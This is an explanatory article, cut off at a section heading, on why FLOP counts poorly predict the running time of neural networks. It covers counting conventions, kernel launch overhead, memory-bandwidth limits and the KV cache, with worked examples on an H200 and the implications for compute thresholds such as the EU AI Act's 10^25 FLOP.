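# Why operation counts do not predict how fast AI models run, and what that means for compute thresholds in policy

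## Operation counts, running time and the rules built on them

An operation count is the number of arithmetic steps that a computation needs. Engineers calculate it from the design of a neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, and often use it to estimate how long the network will take to run, how much energy it will use, or how big a project its training was. Governments have started to write such counts into law. The count describes the arithmetic quite reliably, but a running time predicted from it can be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more. Whether that error matters for a given rule depends on what the rule uses the count for.

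### Models, chips and clocks

A neural network consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called parameters, by which it multiplies its input. During training, the developer runs the network on a large amount of data and adjusts the parameters after each group of examples to reduce the error. Inference means using the trained network. A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

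A dense language model with 30 billion parameters occupies 60 GB of memory at a numerical precision of 16 bits, meaning that each number takes up two bytes. That fits on one accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as the H200, which has 141 GB of memory according to its maker, NVIDIA. Software runs programs called kernels on the chip one after another. Each kernel performs an operation such as a matrix multiplication.

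ACM Queue describes language model inference as having two stages. In the first, which engineers call prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one highly parallel step. In the second, called decode, it generates its answer token by token, because each new token depends on the ones before it. A user experiences prefill as the wait for the first token and decode as the speed at which the rest appear.

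Latency is the wall-clock time from an input to its result. Throughput is the number of results, or tokens, per second across all the inputs that a system handles together. A server usually processes several inputs at once in a batch, which raises throughput. *Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, 2019) points out that batching does not necessarily improve latency and sometimes worsens it. A latency figure is therefore hard to interpret without the conditions under which it was measured. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives a typical protocol for decode: loading the model at 16 bits, processing a prompt of fixed length, discarding five warm-up steps, timing the next thirty tokens with a single input in the batch, and taking the median.

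*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) analyses the training of reasoning models using two measures from the theory of parallel computing: work, the total number of operations, and depth, the longest chain of operations that must happen in sequence. Depth sets a minimum running time however many processors are available, but an operation count measures only work.

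### How the count is made

The basic step is the multiply-accumulate (MAC), which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running sum. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, so one MAC is two FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second.

Multiplying two matrices takes a predictable number of MACs. Suppose the first has m rows and k columns, and the second has k rows and n columns. Each entry of the answer comes from pairing one row of the first with one column of the second, multiplying k pairs of numbers and adding them up, which takes k MACs. The answer has m × n entries. The whole product therefore needs

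m × k × n MACs, or 2 × m × k × n FLOP.

This is the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), and nearly every published count is based on some version of it. The same approach works for image models. Wu writes a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across an image, as seven nested loops with one MAC in the innermost loop, so the count is the product of the seven loop lengths. A layer with a 3 × 3 filter, 32 input channels, 32 output channels and an image of 112 × 112 positions takes about 116 million MACs.

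In a language model, one token enters a layer as a single row of k numbers, so m is 1 and a parameter matrix of size k × n takes k × n MACs, one for each parameter. A model with N parameters therefore takes N MACs per token, or 2N FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this rule and its counterpart for training, 6N FLOP per token. Training takes three times as many operations because each matrix requires two further products of the same size, one to calculate how to change the parameters and one to pass the error back to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide How To Scale Your Model, derives both products. The 30-billion model needs 60 GFLOP (60 billion operations) to process a token in use and 180 GFLOP to train on one.

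The rule has one significant omission, the attention step, where the model compares each token with the earlier ones. The work in this step grows with the length of the text, not with the number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues put the extra operations per token at 2 × layers × context length × width, where width is the number of values that represent a token inside the model. A model with 60 layers and a width of 6,400 has roughly 30 billion parameters, so the rule gives about 60 GFLOP per token. Attention adds less than 0.8 GFLOP with a context of 1,000 tokens, but about 25 GFLOP, or roughly 40% more, with a context of 32,000.

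### Where counts disagree

Operation counts for the same network most commonly disagree by a factor of two. Wu gives 4 GFLOP for one pass through ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, while *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2021) gives 7.6. For the older VGG-16, the figures are 15.8 and 31. Wu follows a computer vision convention of using "FLOPs" and "MACs" interchangeably, while Desislavov and colleagues count the multiplication and addition in each MAC separately, as chip makers do. They double the figures in vision papers before comparing them with hardware ratings. Anyone who doesn't will predict half the running time that the chip's specification implies.

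*Soft Contextualized Encoder For User Defined Text Classification* (2026) still counts a matrix-vector product as one FLOP per matrix entry. The abbreviations are also inconsistent. Desislavov and colleagues write "FLOPs" for a number of operations and "FLOPS" for a rate, and note that many papers use both for the number. "MAC" is ambiguous too, since some authors use it for memory access cost instead of a count of operations.

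The way attention is counted produces a second factor of two. A language model compares each token only with earlier tokens, so half of the full table of comparisons is unnecessary. The Megatron-LM formula counts the whole table, while *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, counts half. For the 60-layer model at 32,000 tokens, attention takes about 49 GFLOP per token by the first method and about 25 by the second. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) tabulates several published rules, including examples of both methods.

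Operation counts also differ in which operations they include. To save memory, the Megatron-LM team discarded intermediate results during training and recomputed them when needed. The team counted the additional forward pass this requires, so its total is about 8N FLOP per token instead of the usual 6N. Both totals are correct, since the higher one includes all the arithmetic the chips performed and the lower one only the arithmetic the model required.

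Between the matrix products, a network applies activation functions (which pass each value through a simple curve) and normalisation steps (which rescale the values). Kaplan and colleagues omitted both from their count. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) counts activation functions and data copying as zero. *Adaptive Inverted-Index Routing for Granular Mixtures-of-Experts* (2026) instead extends the counter in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, with its own values of one FLOP for an exponential, three for an activation function called SiLU and six for another called GELU. These choices barely change the total operation count. Multiplying by a square parameter matrix of width 6,400 takes 82 million FLOP per token, and applying GELU to the 6,400 outputs takes 38,400, less than 0.05% of that.

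Moving numbers between memory and the arithmetic units also takes time, and so does launching a kernel. Neither involves arithmetic, so both add zero FLOP under any of these counting conventions.

### Why people count anyway

Operation counts are attractive mainly because engineers can calculate them without building anything. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Design Automation for Fast, Lightweight, and Effective Deep Learning Models*, class them among the measures that follow directly from a model's architecture, without running the model on hardware. Engineers can therefore compare many candidate designs quickly, and readers can check published figures by hand. Wu similarly explains that theoretical measures spread because they are simple to compute and independent of the hardware. A latency figure, by contrast, goes out of date with the next chip or even the next software release.

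Operation counts are even easier to estimate for language models, because most are transformers, and a transformer's count can be estimated closely from its number of parameters. Desislavov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between parameters and FLOP among transformers, compared with 0.772 among convolutional image networks.

Operation counts also help predict how well a language model performs. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's error falls smoothly as training compute, the total FLOP used in training, increases, provided that model size and data grow with it. This relationship is a large part of why training compute interests policymakers, and it doesn't depend on how long the training took.

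Problems start when people treat operation counts as running times. *Accuracy is not the only Metric that matters* (2023) argues that FLOP can serve as a proxy for execution time, and therefore for energy on given hardware. Zhang and colleagues more cautiously call the count a coarse approximation of latency.

### A prediction for the 30-billion model

How coarse? The obvious way to turn a count into a time is to divide it by the speed of the chip. NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200 at 1,979 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but a footnote adds that this is "with sparsity", meaning that it assumes the chip can skip half the multiplications because the parameters contain zeros in a suitable pattern. A dense model offers no such pattern, so the relevant figure is half as large, about 989 TFLOP/s. The prediction is then

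60 GFLOP ÷ 989 TFLOP/s ≈ 0.06 milliseconds per token,

or more than 16,000 tokens per second for a single user.

In practice, models run much slower than this. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports about 41 milliseconds between tokens for Qwen3-32B, a model of nearly the same size, on a system receiving 16 new requests per second. Some of that gap comes from the load, because the system was producing tokens for many requests at once. But the prediction also fails without that load. *HARISSA* (2026) measured 30.45 milliseconds per token for a 9-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA A40 handling one request at a time. Such a model needs about 18 GFLOP per token, so the chip was performing useful arithmetic at about 0.6 TFLOP/s, far below the 5.6 TFLOP/s that Wu lists for the K80, an NVIDIA chip from 2014.

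In the same measurements, the 9-billion-parameter model took 104 milliseconds to process an entire prompt, about as long as it took to generate three or four tokens. The prompts came from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that are far longer than four tokens. By the 2N rule, a token takes the same number of operations whether the model is reading or writing it, yet reading took much less time per token with the same model on the same chip.

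Latency also depends on software settings, even when the model and chip stay the same. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, raising the maximum number of tokens the server may process in one pass from 512 to 2,048 roughly doubled Qwen3-32B's average wait for a first token, from 4.5 to 9.4 seconds. The same change shortened the wait for the smaller Qwen3-8B from 103 to 72 milliseconds. Prompts and answers stayed the same length, so the operation count per request under the 2N rule did not change for either model.

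### Three kinds of rule

A rule can use operations in several ways, and the gap between count and time does not affect them equally.

Some rules set a threshold on total operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, which the 30-billion-parameter model would reach after about 56 trillion training tokens. That calculation uses the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Running time matters only if an outsider who lacks those numbers tries to infer the total from how many chips ran and for how long.

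Other rules set a threshold on a rate. United States export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which combines its peak operations per second with the bit length of the numbers. TPP describes the chip, not any model, but it is based on the same kind of peak figure used to calculate the 0.06 milliseconds above.

The remaining kind is a budget over time, as when a laboratory allots a research team 10,000 chip-hours a month. A chip-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour, whatever it computes. A budget in chip-hours counts the time chips spend waiting, but the same budget converted into FLOP at the chip's peak rate does not. With the FLOP budget, a team whose chips averaged 1% of their peak rate could occupy the hardware for a hundred times as long before running out.

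## How well operation counts predict measured latency

Engineers usually use operation counts to compare models, and few expect to get an accurate latency by dividing a count by a chip's rated speed. If one network needs half the operations of another, they expect it to run faster, perhaps twice as fast. Comparing models this way requires less accuracy than predicting latency, because an error that affects both models equally cancels out. Studies of such comparisons have found anything from close agreement between operation counts and measured latency to none. The agreement depends largely on how different the models are and on whether the chip or the software around it is slower.

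### Rankings that change with the device

*ShuffleNet V2* (2018), a paper on efficient image networks, argued early on against relying on operation counts. It called FLOP an "indirect" metric and speed a "direct" one, and attributed the difference between them to factors such as memory access and device characteristics. It advised designers to measure speed on the device where the model will run.

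Later measurements support that advice. Tang, Han and colleagues (2021), in *To Bridge Neural Network Design and Real-World Performance*, timed about ten thousand network configurations on seven chips for phones and other small devices. In one example, the image network MobileNetV2 needs 300 million MACs and its successor, MobileNetV3, needs 219 million. MobileNetV3 ran 25% faster on an ARM phone processor, roughly in line with its lower MAC count, but 71% slower on Intel's Movidius chip. The effect of adding a small component called a squeeze-and-excitation block also varied widely between chips. It added almost no latency on the phone processor, but Tang and colleagues put the added latency at 15 times on the Kendryte accelerator and 51 times on Google's Edge TPU.

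Rankings also change on server hardware. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared families of image models on a V100, an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). EfficientNets were among the most accurate models for a given number of FLOP, but Swin Transformers were more accurate for a given throughput. This is partly because the designers of EfficientNets had optimised them for a low FLOP count. Optimising for a low count tends to produce models that need fewer FLOP, whether or not they run faster.

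Operation count can predict latency well for one group of models and poorly for another on the same chip. Ponomarev, Matveev and Oseledets (2020), in *LETI*, timed 9,894 image networks on the GPU of a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 970. The networks fell into two clusters, one at around 65 milliseconds and one at around 225. Operation count predicted latency well in the fast cluster and poorly in the slow one. The clusters also overlapped in operation count. At 3.5 billion operations, networks with the same number and types of layers differed more than twofold in latency.

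Ponomarev and colleagues found that a straight line fitted to FLOP predicted latency to within 10% for only 13.3% of the networks. When they split the networks by peak memory use and fitted a line to each group, the share rose to 92.5%, so FLOP was quite informative within each group. They also ran the full set of about 423,000 designs on a V100, where latency averaged about 5 milliseconds and was only weakly related to FLOP. They attributed this to the models being very small for such a powerful GPU.

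### Recent measurements

Newer studies continue to find large gaps. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, timed ten well-known image networks on a quad-core board with 8 GB of memory and reported no correlation between MACs and inference time. Ten models is a small sample, and the paper doesn't give the batch size. But it also includes a simpler test with three tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits:

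- Ordinary convolutions with 5 × 5 filters needed 1,185,800 MACs and took 3.3 milliseconds.
- Pairs of smaller filters needed 616,616 MACs and took 4.0 milliseconds.
- Separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own and then mix the channels in a second step, needed 125,440 MACs and took 6.0 milliseconds.

The number of MACs fell by a factor of more than nine while the time nearly doubled.

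To find out why, Lee and colleagues broke down the running time of four larger networks by operation. Convolution layers took more than 70% of the time in all four. In ResNet-50 and InceptionV4, nearly all of that was the convolution itself. In Xception, which uses separable convolutions, it was only about half. Most of the rest went on selecting parts of arrays and allocating memory, which involve no MACs. They also timed the convolution layers of two of the networks on a desktop computer:

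| Device | InceptionV4 | Xception |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded board | 782 ms | 2,510 ms |
| Desktop processor, 24 cores | 36 ms | 14 ms |
| Desktop GPU | 9.4 ms | 3.2 ms |

Xception needs fewer MACs than InceptionV4 and, as the count suggests, ran faster on the desktop. On the board, it took more than three times as long as InceptionV4. The extra array operations explain only part of this, since Xception's convolutions alone took 1,269 milliseconds against InceptionV4's 766. The board's software probably had no efficient kernel for separable convolutions. The breakdown is somewhat uncertain because the times came from PyTorch's profiler, which adds a little time to every operation it records and so tends to exaggerate the share of small ones.

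Operation counts can be a poor guide to running time even for a single layer. In *FLOPs vs Real Work*, Barba Roque and Cruz (2026) timed convolution layers on an RTX 4090, a desktop GPU, running each configuration 2,000 times. In one experiment, they enlarged the filter and shrank the image while keeping the FLOP count constant, and the running time generally rose. In another, they added output channels one at a time. The FLOP count rose smoothly, but the running time rose in jumps, for example at 101, 192 and 257 channels. Layers whose channel count was a multiple of four ran 17–20% faster than the others. Barba Roque and Cruz suggest that the size of the chip's cache and NVIDIA's choice of algorithm for each layer size cause these patterns.

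They also tested a formula from an earlier study that corrects the FLOP count with factors fitted to each GPU. Its prediction was within about 5% of the measured latency in one experiment but too low in most of the others, in one case by about half. Some of the error may come from the replication, since the earlier study did not publish its fitting code and they had to guess several settings.

The most direct test for language models is *MobileLLM-Flash* (Huang, Fedorov and colleagues at Meta, 2026), which measured 100 model designs on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone with a sequence length of about 2,000 tokens. It compared the rankings by FLOP and by latency using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.46 for prefill and 0.55 for decode. Ignoring ties, the design with fewer FLOP was therefore faster in about 73% of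 pairs for prefill and 78% for decode, compared with 50% for guessing. Parameter count predicted latency less well, with a tau of 0.40 for both.

Latency on this phone was still quite predictable from details of each design, such as its depth, its width and the type of attention in each layer. Huang and colleagues used these details to fit a statistical model to about 800 latency measurements, and in cross-validation the model explained 97% of the variation. The FLOP count omits much of this information because it reduces the whole design to one number.

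*CARB* (2026) reports a result more favourable to operation counts, a correlation of 0.89 between FLOP and latency across configurations of convolutional image networks. This isn't directly comparable with the phone result, because correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, and a few very large models can raise it. The configurations in *CARB* differed in batch size as well as architecture. The Meta designs all had between 10 and 16 layers, so many were close in size and a small error was enough to put two of them in the wrong order.

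### The fixed cost of software

One reason for these errors is that the GPU is often idle between instructions. An ordinary processor (CPU) runs the model's program and issues kernels to the GPU one by one. For each operation, a framework such as PyTorch checks the shapes and types of the arrays, selects a suitable kernel and passes it to the driver, which places it in the GPU's queue. The CPU doesn't wait for a kernel to finish before issuing the next one. If kernels take longer to run than to issue, a queue builds up and the GPU stays busy. If they take less time, the GPU finishes each one before the next arrives and sits idle in between.

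Latency is therefore roughly the larger of two times:

latency ≈ max(number of kernels × issuing time per kernel, total execution time).

Suppose a model uses 300 kernels and the CPU needs 5 microseconds to issue each, or 1.5 milliseconds in total. If the GPU needs 1 millisecond to execute them, the latency is 1.5 milliseconds. If an engineer then halves the model's operations but keeps the same number of kernels, execution time falls to 0.5 milliseconds, but the latency is still 1.5. Had execution originally taken 6 milliseconds, the same redesign would have cut the latency from 6 milliseconds to 3. In practice, a model mixes long and short kernels, so the GPU may wait for the CPU in some parts and fall behind it in others. The true latency is therefore somewhat above the larger of the total issue time and the total execution time.

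Five microseconds is a realistic estimate of the time needed to launch a kernel, and if anything a low one. *TaxBreak* (Vellaisamy, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) measured the launch of an empty kernel and found a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds on an H200 and 4.7 on an H100. The framework's own work adds to this. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the total CPU time in PyTorch's default mode was about 13.7 microseconds per kernel. Kernels written in Triton, a programming language for GPUs, can take far longer to launch. *The Anatomy of a Triton Attention Kernel* (2025) reports launch overheads of 100 to 300 microseconds, which is longer than the kernels take to run on sequences below about 1,000 tokens.

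GPT-2's latency is limited by the CPU at small batch sizes and by the GPU at larger ones. The model uses about 380 kernels per pass, whatever the batch size. With one input on an H200, the CPU took 5.0 milliseconds to issue them, and the GPU was busy for 1.7 milliseconds. With 16 inputs, the CPU took 5.5 milliseconds and the GPU 15.4. The GPU became the slower of the two between four and eight inputs. Below that point, adding inputs increases the operation count but has little effect on latency.

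Fernandez, Kahn and colleagues (2023) named this effect in *The Framework Tax*. They ran BERT, a language model that reads text but doesn't generate it, on an NVIDIA RTX-8000. One input of 128 tokens took 13.6 milliseconds. They then tried a batch of four inputs, a single input of 512 tokens, and a model twice as wide. Each required roughly four times as many operations but took 13.4 milliseconds.

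A model with fewer operations can be slower if it needs more kernels. Fernandez and colleagues tested Funnel Transformer, which uses 42% fewer MACs than BERT because it shortens the text as it passes through the network. It trains 33% faster than BERT because training processes large amounts of data at once, but it is slower at inference because the steps that shorten the text add kernels. The researchers found that when software limits speed, a model's depth predicts its latency reasonably well but its FLOP count does not.

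Launch overhead also partly explains why models take longer per operation to write text than to read it. In the *TaxBreak* measurements, Llama-3.2-1B on an H100 took 22 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt and about 19 milliseconds to generate each new token. By the 2N rule, the prompt takes 512 times as many operations as one token, but the model launches about 850 kernels in either case.

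The overhead can also be large for other types of language model. *Serving Masked Diffusion LLMs* (2026) covers models that generate text by filling in blanks instead of writing from left to right. An H200 GPU handling a single request executed kernels only 24% of the time. The CPU spent the other 76% on tasks such as tracking which blanks remained and preparing the next pass.

Faster GPUs make the problem worse because they shorten the time spent executing kernels but not the time spent issuing them. In the example with 300 kernels, a GPU that needs 6 milliseconds for execution could become four times faster before the 1.5 milliseconds of issuing became the limit, and further speedups would not reduce latency. Fernandez and colleagues found that BERT with a single input ran slower on an A100 than on the older V100, although the A100's peak rate is 2.75 times as high. When issuing is the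 limit, the CPU's speed can matter more than the GPU's. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that their H200 system spent 10–29% less time issuing kernels than their H100 system, even though its GPU ran at a lower clock speed. They attribute this to the H200 system's faster CPU.

*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* uses ten kernels to illustrate a layer of a 7-billion-parameter model. If each of the 30-billion-parameter model's 60 layers also needs ten, the CPU must issue 600 kernels per token. At 4.5 microseconds each, this takes 2.7 milliseconds, about 45 times the 0.06 milliseconds that the operation count predicts. At GPT-2's 13.7 microseconds each, it would take 8.2 milliseconds. Launch overhead probably isn't what limits a model of this size, though, because the H200 takes even longer to read the parameters from memory, and the CPU can issue kernels in the meantime. Launch overhead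 matters most for small models and short inputs.

### What fusion and recorded graphs recover

Engineers can reduce the overhead through kernel fusion, which combines several operations into one kernel so that fewer kernels are launched. Halving the 300 kernels in the example would cut the issuing time from 1.5 to 0.75 milliseconds. For one 512-token prompt on an H200, FlashAttention-2, a widely used fused kernel for attention, cut the number of kernels in Llama-3.2-1B from 850 to 791 and the latency from 19.5 to 18.1 milliseconds. With eight prompts of 2,048 tokens, the latency fell from 304 to 96 milliseconds, but Vellaisamy and colleagues attribute most of that drop to reduced memory traffic.

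Compilers can fuse operations automatically. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, found that compilation reduced the number of kernels by a factor of 1.9 to 2.8. For one model on NVIDIA's Thor chip, however, the compiler added kernels that copied and converted data, which increased the GPU's execution time. In *The Framework Tax*, two runtimes that compile the model in advance were on average 34% and 71% faster than PyTorch with a single input. Above a batch size of 16, all three ran at similar speeds.

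The other approach leaves the kernels unchanged but launches them together. In NVIDIA's version, CUDA Graphs, the software records a sequence of kernels once and then launches the whole sequence as a single unit, and the GPU moves from one kernel to the next without involving the CPU (*PyGraph*, 2025). In the example, one launch replaces 300. Halving the execution time from 1 millisecond to 0.5 would then nearly halve the latency, as one would expect from the operation count.

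*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* used CUDA Graphs to test how much latency comes from launching kernels. The kernels were the same with and without graphs, so any difference had to come from the CPU side. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen-2.5-7B, generating one token on an H100 took 14.8 milliseconds without graphs and 11.8 with them, a speed-up of 1.26 times. On an L4, a cheaper GPU whose memory is less than a tenth as fast, the time fell only from 64.5 to 62.5 milliseconds, because the L4 was already busy reading from memory. Batching four inputs together also reduced the speed-up on the H100, to 1.11 times.

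A recorded graph works only if the shapes of its arrays stay the same. *CoRun* (2026) describes the usual workaround. The software records graphs for a set of sizes and pads smaller batches to fit, so a batch of 31 tokens runs on a graph for 32. This increases the operation count but often reduces latency. Prompts vary too much in length for padding to work well, so serving software typically uses graphs for decode and issues kernels one by one for prefill.

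*Foundry* (2026) describes CUDA Graphs as a "de facto mechanism" for speeding up language models. Measurements in PyTorch's default mode, including most of those in *TaxBreak*, therefore probably overstate the overhead during decode in a well-run commercial service. But graphs don't remove all of the CPU's work. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) points to delays from splitting text into tokens and from coordinating several GPUs, which can compound each other.

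### When counts rank models correctly

Counts work best when a single architecture changes in size, the device and software stay the same, and there is enough work to keep the chip busy. Dehghani and colleagues provide a good example with ViT-Base, an image model that cuts a picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Larger patches mean fewer tokens and so fewer operations. They measured the time per image on 64 of Google's TPU v3 chips:

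| Patch size | GFLOP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 78.5 | 7.17 ms |
| 16 × 16 | 17.6 | 1.30 ms |
| 32 × 32 | 4.4 | 0.39 ms |
| 64 × 64 | 0.93 | 0.11 ms |

From top to bottom, the FLOP count falls by a factor of 84 and the time by a factor of 65. The order is the same on both measures, and the ratios are fairly close. *Efficiency-Effectiveness Reranking FLOPs for LLM-based Rerankers* (2025) also found that latency rose with FLOP for both of the language models it examined for sorting search results, Qwen-7B and Flan-T5-XXL.

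Dehghani and colleagues conclude that most measures of efficiency agree within one family of models, but they note an exception. They enlarged a small ViT either by adding layers or by widening the existing ones. A 48-layer version and a wide version had similar FLOP counts, and the deep one looked like the better choice for its accuracy. It had no clear advantage when they measured time per image, because layers have to run one after another while the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel. The Meta designs all came from one original model and ran on one phone, but they also differed in depth, as well as in which layers used attention. Comparing their operation counts still gave the wrong answer about which design was faster for about a quarter of the pairs.

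Large batches improve the prediction because they make operations take longer to execute than to issue, but they only remove the error caused by launch overhead. Fernandez and colleagues found that FLOP remained a poor predictor across different architectures even at large batch sizes, since some operations take much longer per FLOP than others. A model with far fewer operations can even be slower. The digit-recognition network with a ninth of the MACs was the slowest of the three because it used a different type of layer.

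### Measuring latency

The alternative to counting operations is to time the model, but the first few runs are usually slow because the software is still loading libraries and trying out different versions of its kernels. Researchers therefore discard some warm-up runs. Fernandez and colleagues discarded 10 and averaged the next 100, and Vellaisamy and colleagues discarded 50 and averaged 150. Ponomarev and colleagues ran the model at least 300 times on a phone and started again if the standard deviation exceeded 10% of the mean.

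Timing code also has to wait for the GPU to finish. The CPU issues kernels without waiting for them to complete, so a program that reads the clock right after the last launch measures only the time taken to issue them. In the example where execution takes 6 milliseconds, it would report about 1.5 milliseconds. The program needs to synchronise (wait until the GPU has finished everything in its queue) both before starting the clock and before stopping it.

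Taking the median of repeated runs limits the effect of an occasional slow run, but it doesn't help if the whole session is slow. An early draft of *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* reported that CUDA Graphs made the H100 1.72 times faster, based on a single session in which the run without graphs happened to take 20.6 milliseconds. Ten new sessions gave a speedup of 1.26 times. In a separate set of three sessions, the median time without graphs ranged from 14.9 to 27.3 milliseconds for the same model on the same type of GPU.

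Profilers are useful for finding which parts of a run take the most time, but not for measuring the total time. In the same study, switching on PyTorch's profiler raised the time per token on the H100 from 17 to 54 milliseconds.

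## Memory traffic as the limit on speed

A chip can only multiply numbers that have reached its arithmetic units. A large language model's parameters don't fit in the small, fast memory on the processor, so they sit in separate memory chips beside it, and the processor reads them as it needs them. When a model generates text for one user, this reading takes about 200 times as long as the arithmetic, even on a chip with very fast memory.

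### The roofline bound

Memory traffic is the number of bytes that move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and bandwidth is the number of bytes the memory can transfer per second. A computation takes at least as long as its operations would at the chip's peak rate. It also takes at least as long as its memory traffic would at full bandwidth. Therefore

time ≥ max(FLOP ÷ peak FLOP/s, bytes ÷ bandwidth).

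The bound is the larger of the two times, not their sum, because a chip can fetch the next numbers while it works on the current ones. If the chip could never do both at once, the time would be the sum, which is at most twice the larger.

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a computation performs per byte of memory traffic. Dividing the operation count by the minimum time turns the bound into a limit on speed:

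FLOP/s ≤ min(peak FLOP/s, bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

*Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2008) introduced this formula for multicore processors. On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upwards and then runs flat at the peak rate, like the outline of a roof. The corner is the chip's balance point. A computation with an intensity below that point is memory-bound, and removing operations doesn't reduce its minimum time unless it also reduces the number of bytes moved. Above that point, the computation is compute-bound and the operation count sets the minimum time.

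For the H200, the balance point is

989 TFLOP/s ÷ 4.8 TB/s ≈ 206 FLOP per byte.

To reach its peak rate at 16 bits, the chip must therefore perform about 412 operations for every number it reads. Williams and colleagues tested four computers with balance points between 0.33 and 6.7 FLOP per byte. They ran four scientific programs on each, and the bound held in all 16 cases.

### Generating one token

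In decode, a dense model performs 2 FLOP per token for every 2-byte parameter it reads, an arithmetic intensity of 1. An H200 needs only 0.06 milliseconds for the 30-billion-parameter model's arithmetic, but to read the parameters it needs at least

60 GB ÷ 4.8 TB/s = 12.5 milliseconds.

A single user can therefore receive at most 80 tokens per second, although the operation count alone would allow 16,000. At that speed the chip performs 4.8 TFLOP/s, about 0.5% of its peak. A chip with twice the arithmetic speed and the same memory would have the same limit.

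Real systems are slower than the bound, sometimes much slower. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* compares measured decode times with the minimum time needed to read the parameters and stored context at full bandwidth. With a context of 2,048 tokens, Qwen-2.5-7B used a smaller share of the available bandwidth on GPUs with faster memory. The minimum was 81% of the measured time on an L4, 72% on an L40S, 31% on an A100 and 27% on an H100.

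The paper attributes the shortfall on the H100 to launch overhead, but its experiment supports this only in part. The measured time was 14.8 milliseconds, about 10.9 more than the minimum of about 3.9, and using CUDA Graphs saved only about 3 of those 10.9 milliseconds. Many of the kernels may be too short to reach full memory bandwidth. If so, a 30-billion-parameter model should come closer to its minimum time, because its matrices are larger.

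Even on the H100, where the memory calculation was wrong by a factor of nearly four, it was much more accurate than the operation count. Dividing the model's roughly 15 GFLOP per token by the chip's peak rate gives 0.015 milliseconds, which is wrong by a factor of nearly a thousand.

### Sharing the read across a batch

A server can read each parameter once and use it for every sequence in a batch. The arithmetic grows with the number of sequences while the reading time stays the same. Ignoring attention for the moment, the 30-billion-parameter model has these minimum times per step on an H200:

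| Sequences | Arithmetic | Reading parameters | Maximum tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 ms | 12.5 ms | 80 |
| 16 | 0.97 ms | 12.5 ms | 1,280 |
| 64 | 3.9 ms | 12.5 ms | 5,120 |
| 206 | 12.5 ms | 12.5 ms | 16,500 |
| 412 | 25 ms | 12.5 ms | 16,500 |

The server can process up to 206 sequences at once with almost no slowdown, so each user still gets up to 80 tokens per second. Beyond that, each step takes longer and total throughput stops rising. The figure of 16,000 tokens per second is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the whole server, but it is 200 times the most that any one user can get.

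### The stored context

Attention makes this sharing less effective. For each new token, it needs two lists of numbers from every earlier token, called the key and the value. Software stores these in memory instead of recalculating them at every step. This store is the KV cache. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives its size for one sequence as

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number.

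Heads are parts of the attention step that run in parallel. In many recent models, several heads share one set of keys and values, and each set is called a KV head. Suppose the 30-billion-parameter model has 60 layers, each with 50 heads of 128 numbers, and every five heads share a set. Each layer then has 10 KV heads, and each token of context takes 307,200 bytes. A context of 1,000 tokens needs 0.3 GB, and one of 32,000 tokens needs 9.8 GB.

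Each sequence has its own cache, so batching doesn't reduce this part of the traffic. *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) writes the bytes read per decode step as

parameter bytes + batch size × cache bytes per sequence.

With eight sequences of 32,000 tokens, the example model reads about 139 GB from memory per step. The reads take 29 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.9, so memory traffic limits throughput to about 280 tokens per second. A ninth sequence wouldn't fit in the H200's 141 GB.

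Contexts longer than about 1,000 tokens keep the model memory-bound at any batch size. Reading 1,000 tokens of cache takes 0.064 milliseconds, slightly longer than the arithmetic for one new token, so beyond that length each additional sequence adds more reading time than arithmetic time. The 206 sequences in the table therefore apply only to very short texts. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) reports a similar limit for one layer of a different model, where batching separate sequences could make arithmetic time match reading time only for contexts shorter than about 200 tokens.

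*HiKV* (2026) reports a simulation of Llama-3-8B with long contexts in which the key-value cache accounted for about 20% of memory traffic with one sequence and over 90% with 64 sequences.

A model's parameter count does not reliably predict the size of its cache. Singh calculates 0.82 MB per token for Llama-2-13B, whose heads do not share keys and values, but 0.33 MB for the much larger Llama-3-70B, where eight heads share each set. DeepSeek-V2, which stores a compressed version of the keys and values, uses 0.07 MB. At long contexts, the decode speeds of two models with the same operation count can therefore differ by a factor of several.

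### Why counts work better for prompts

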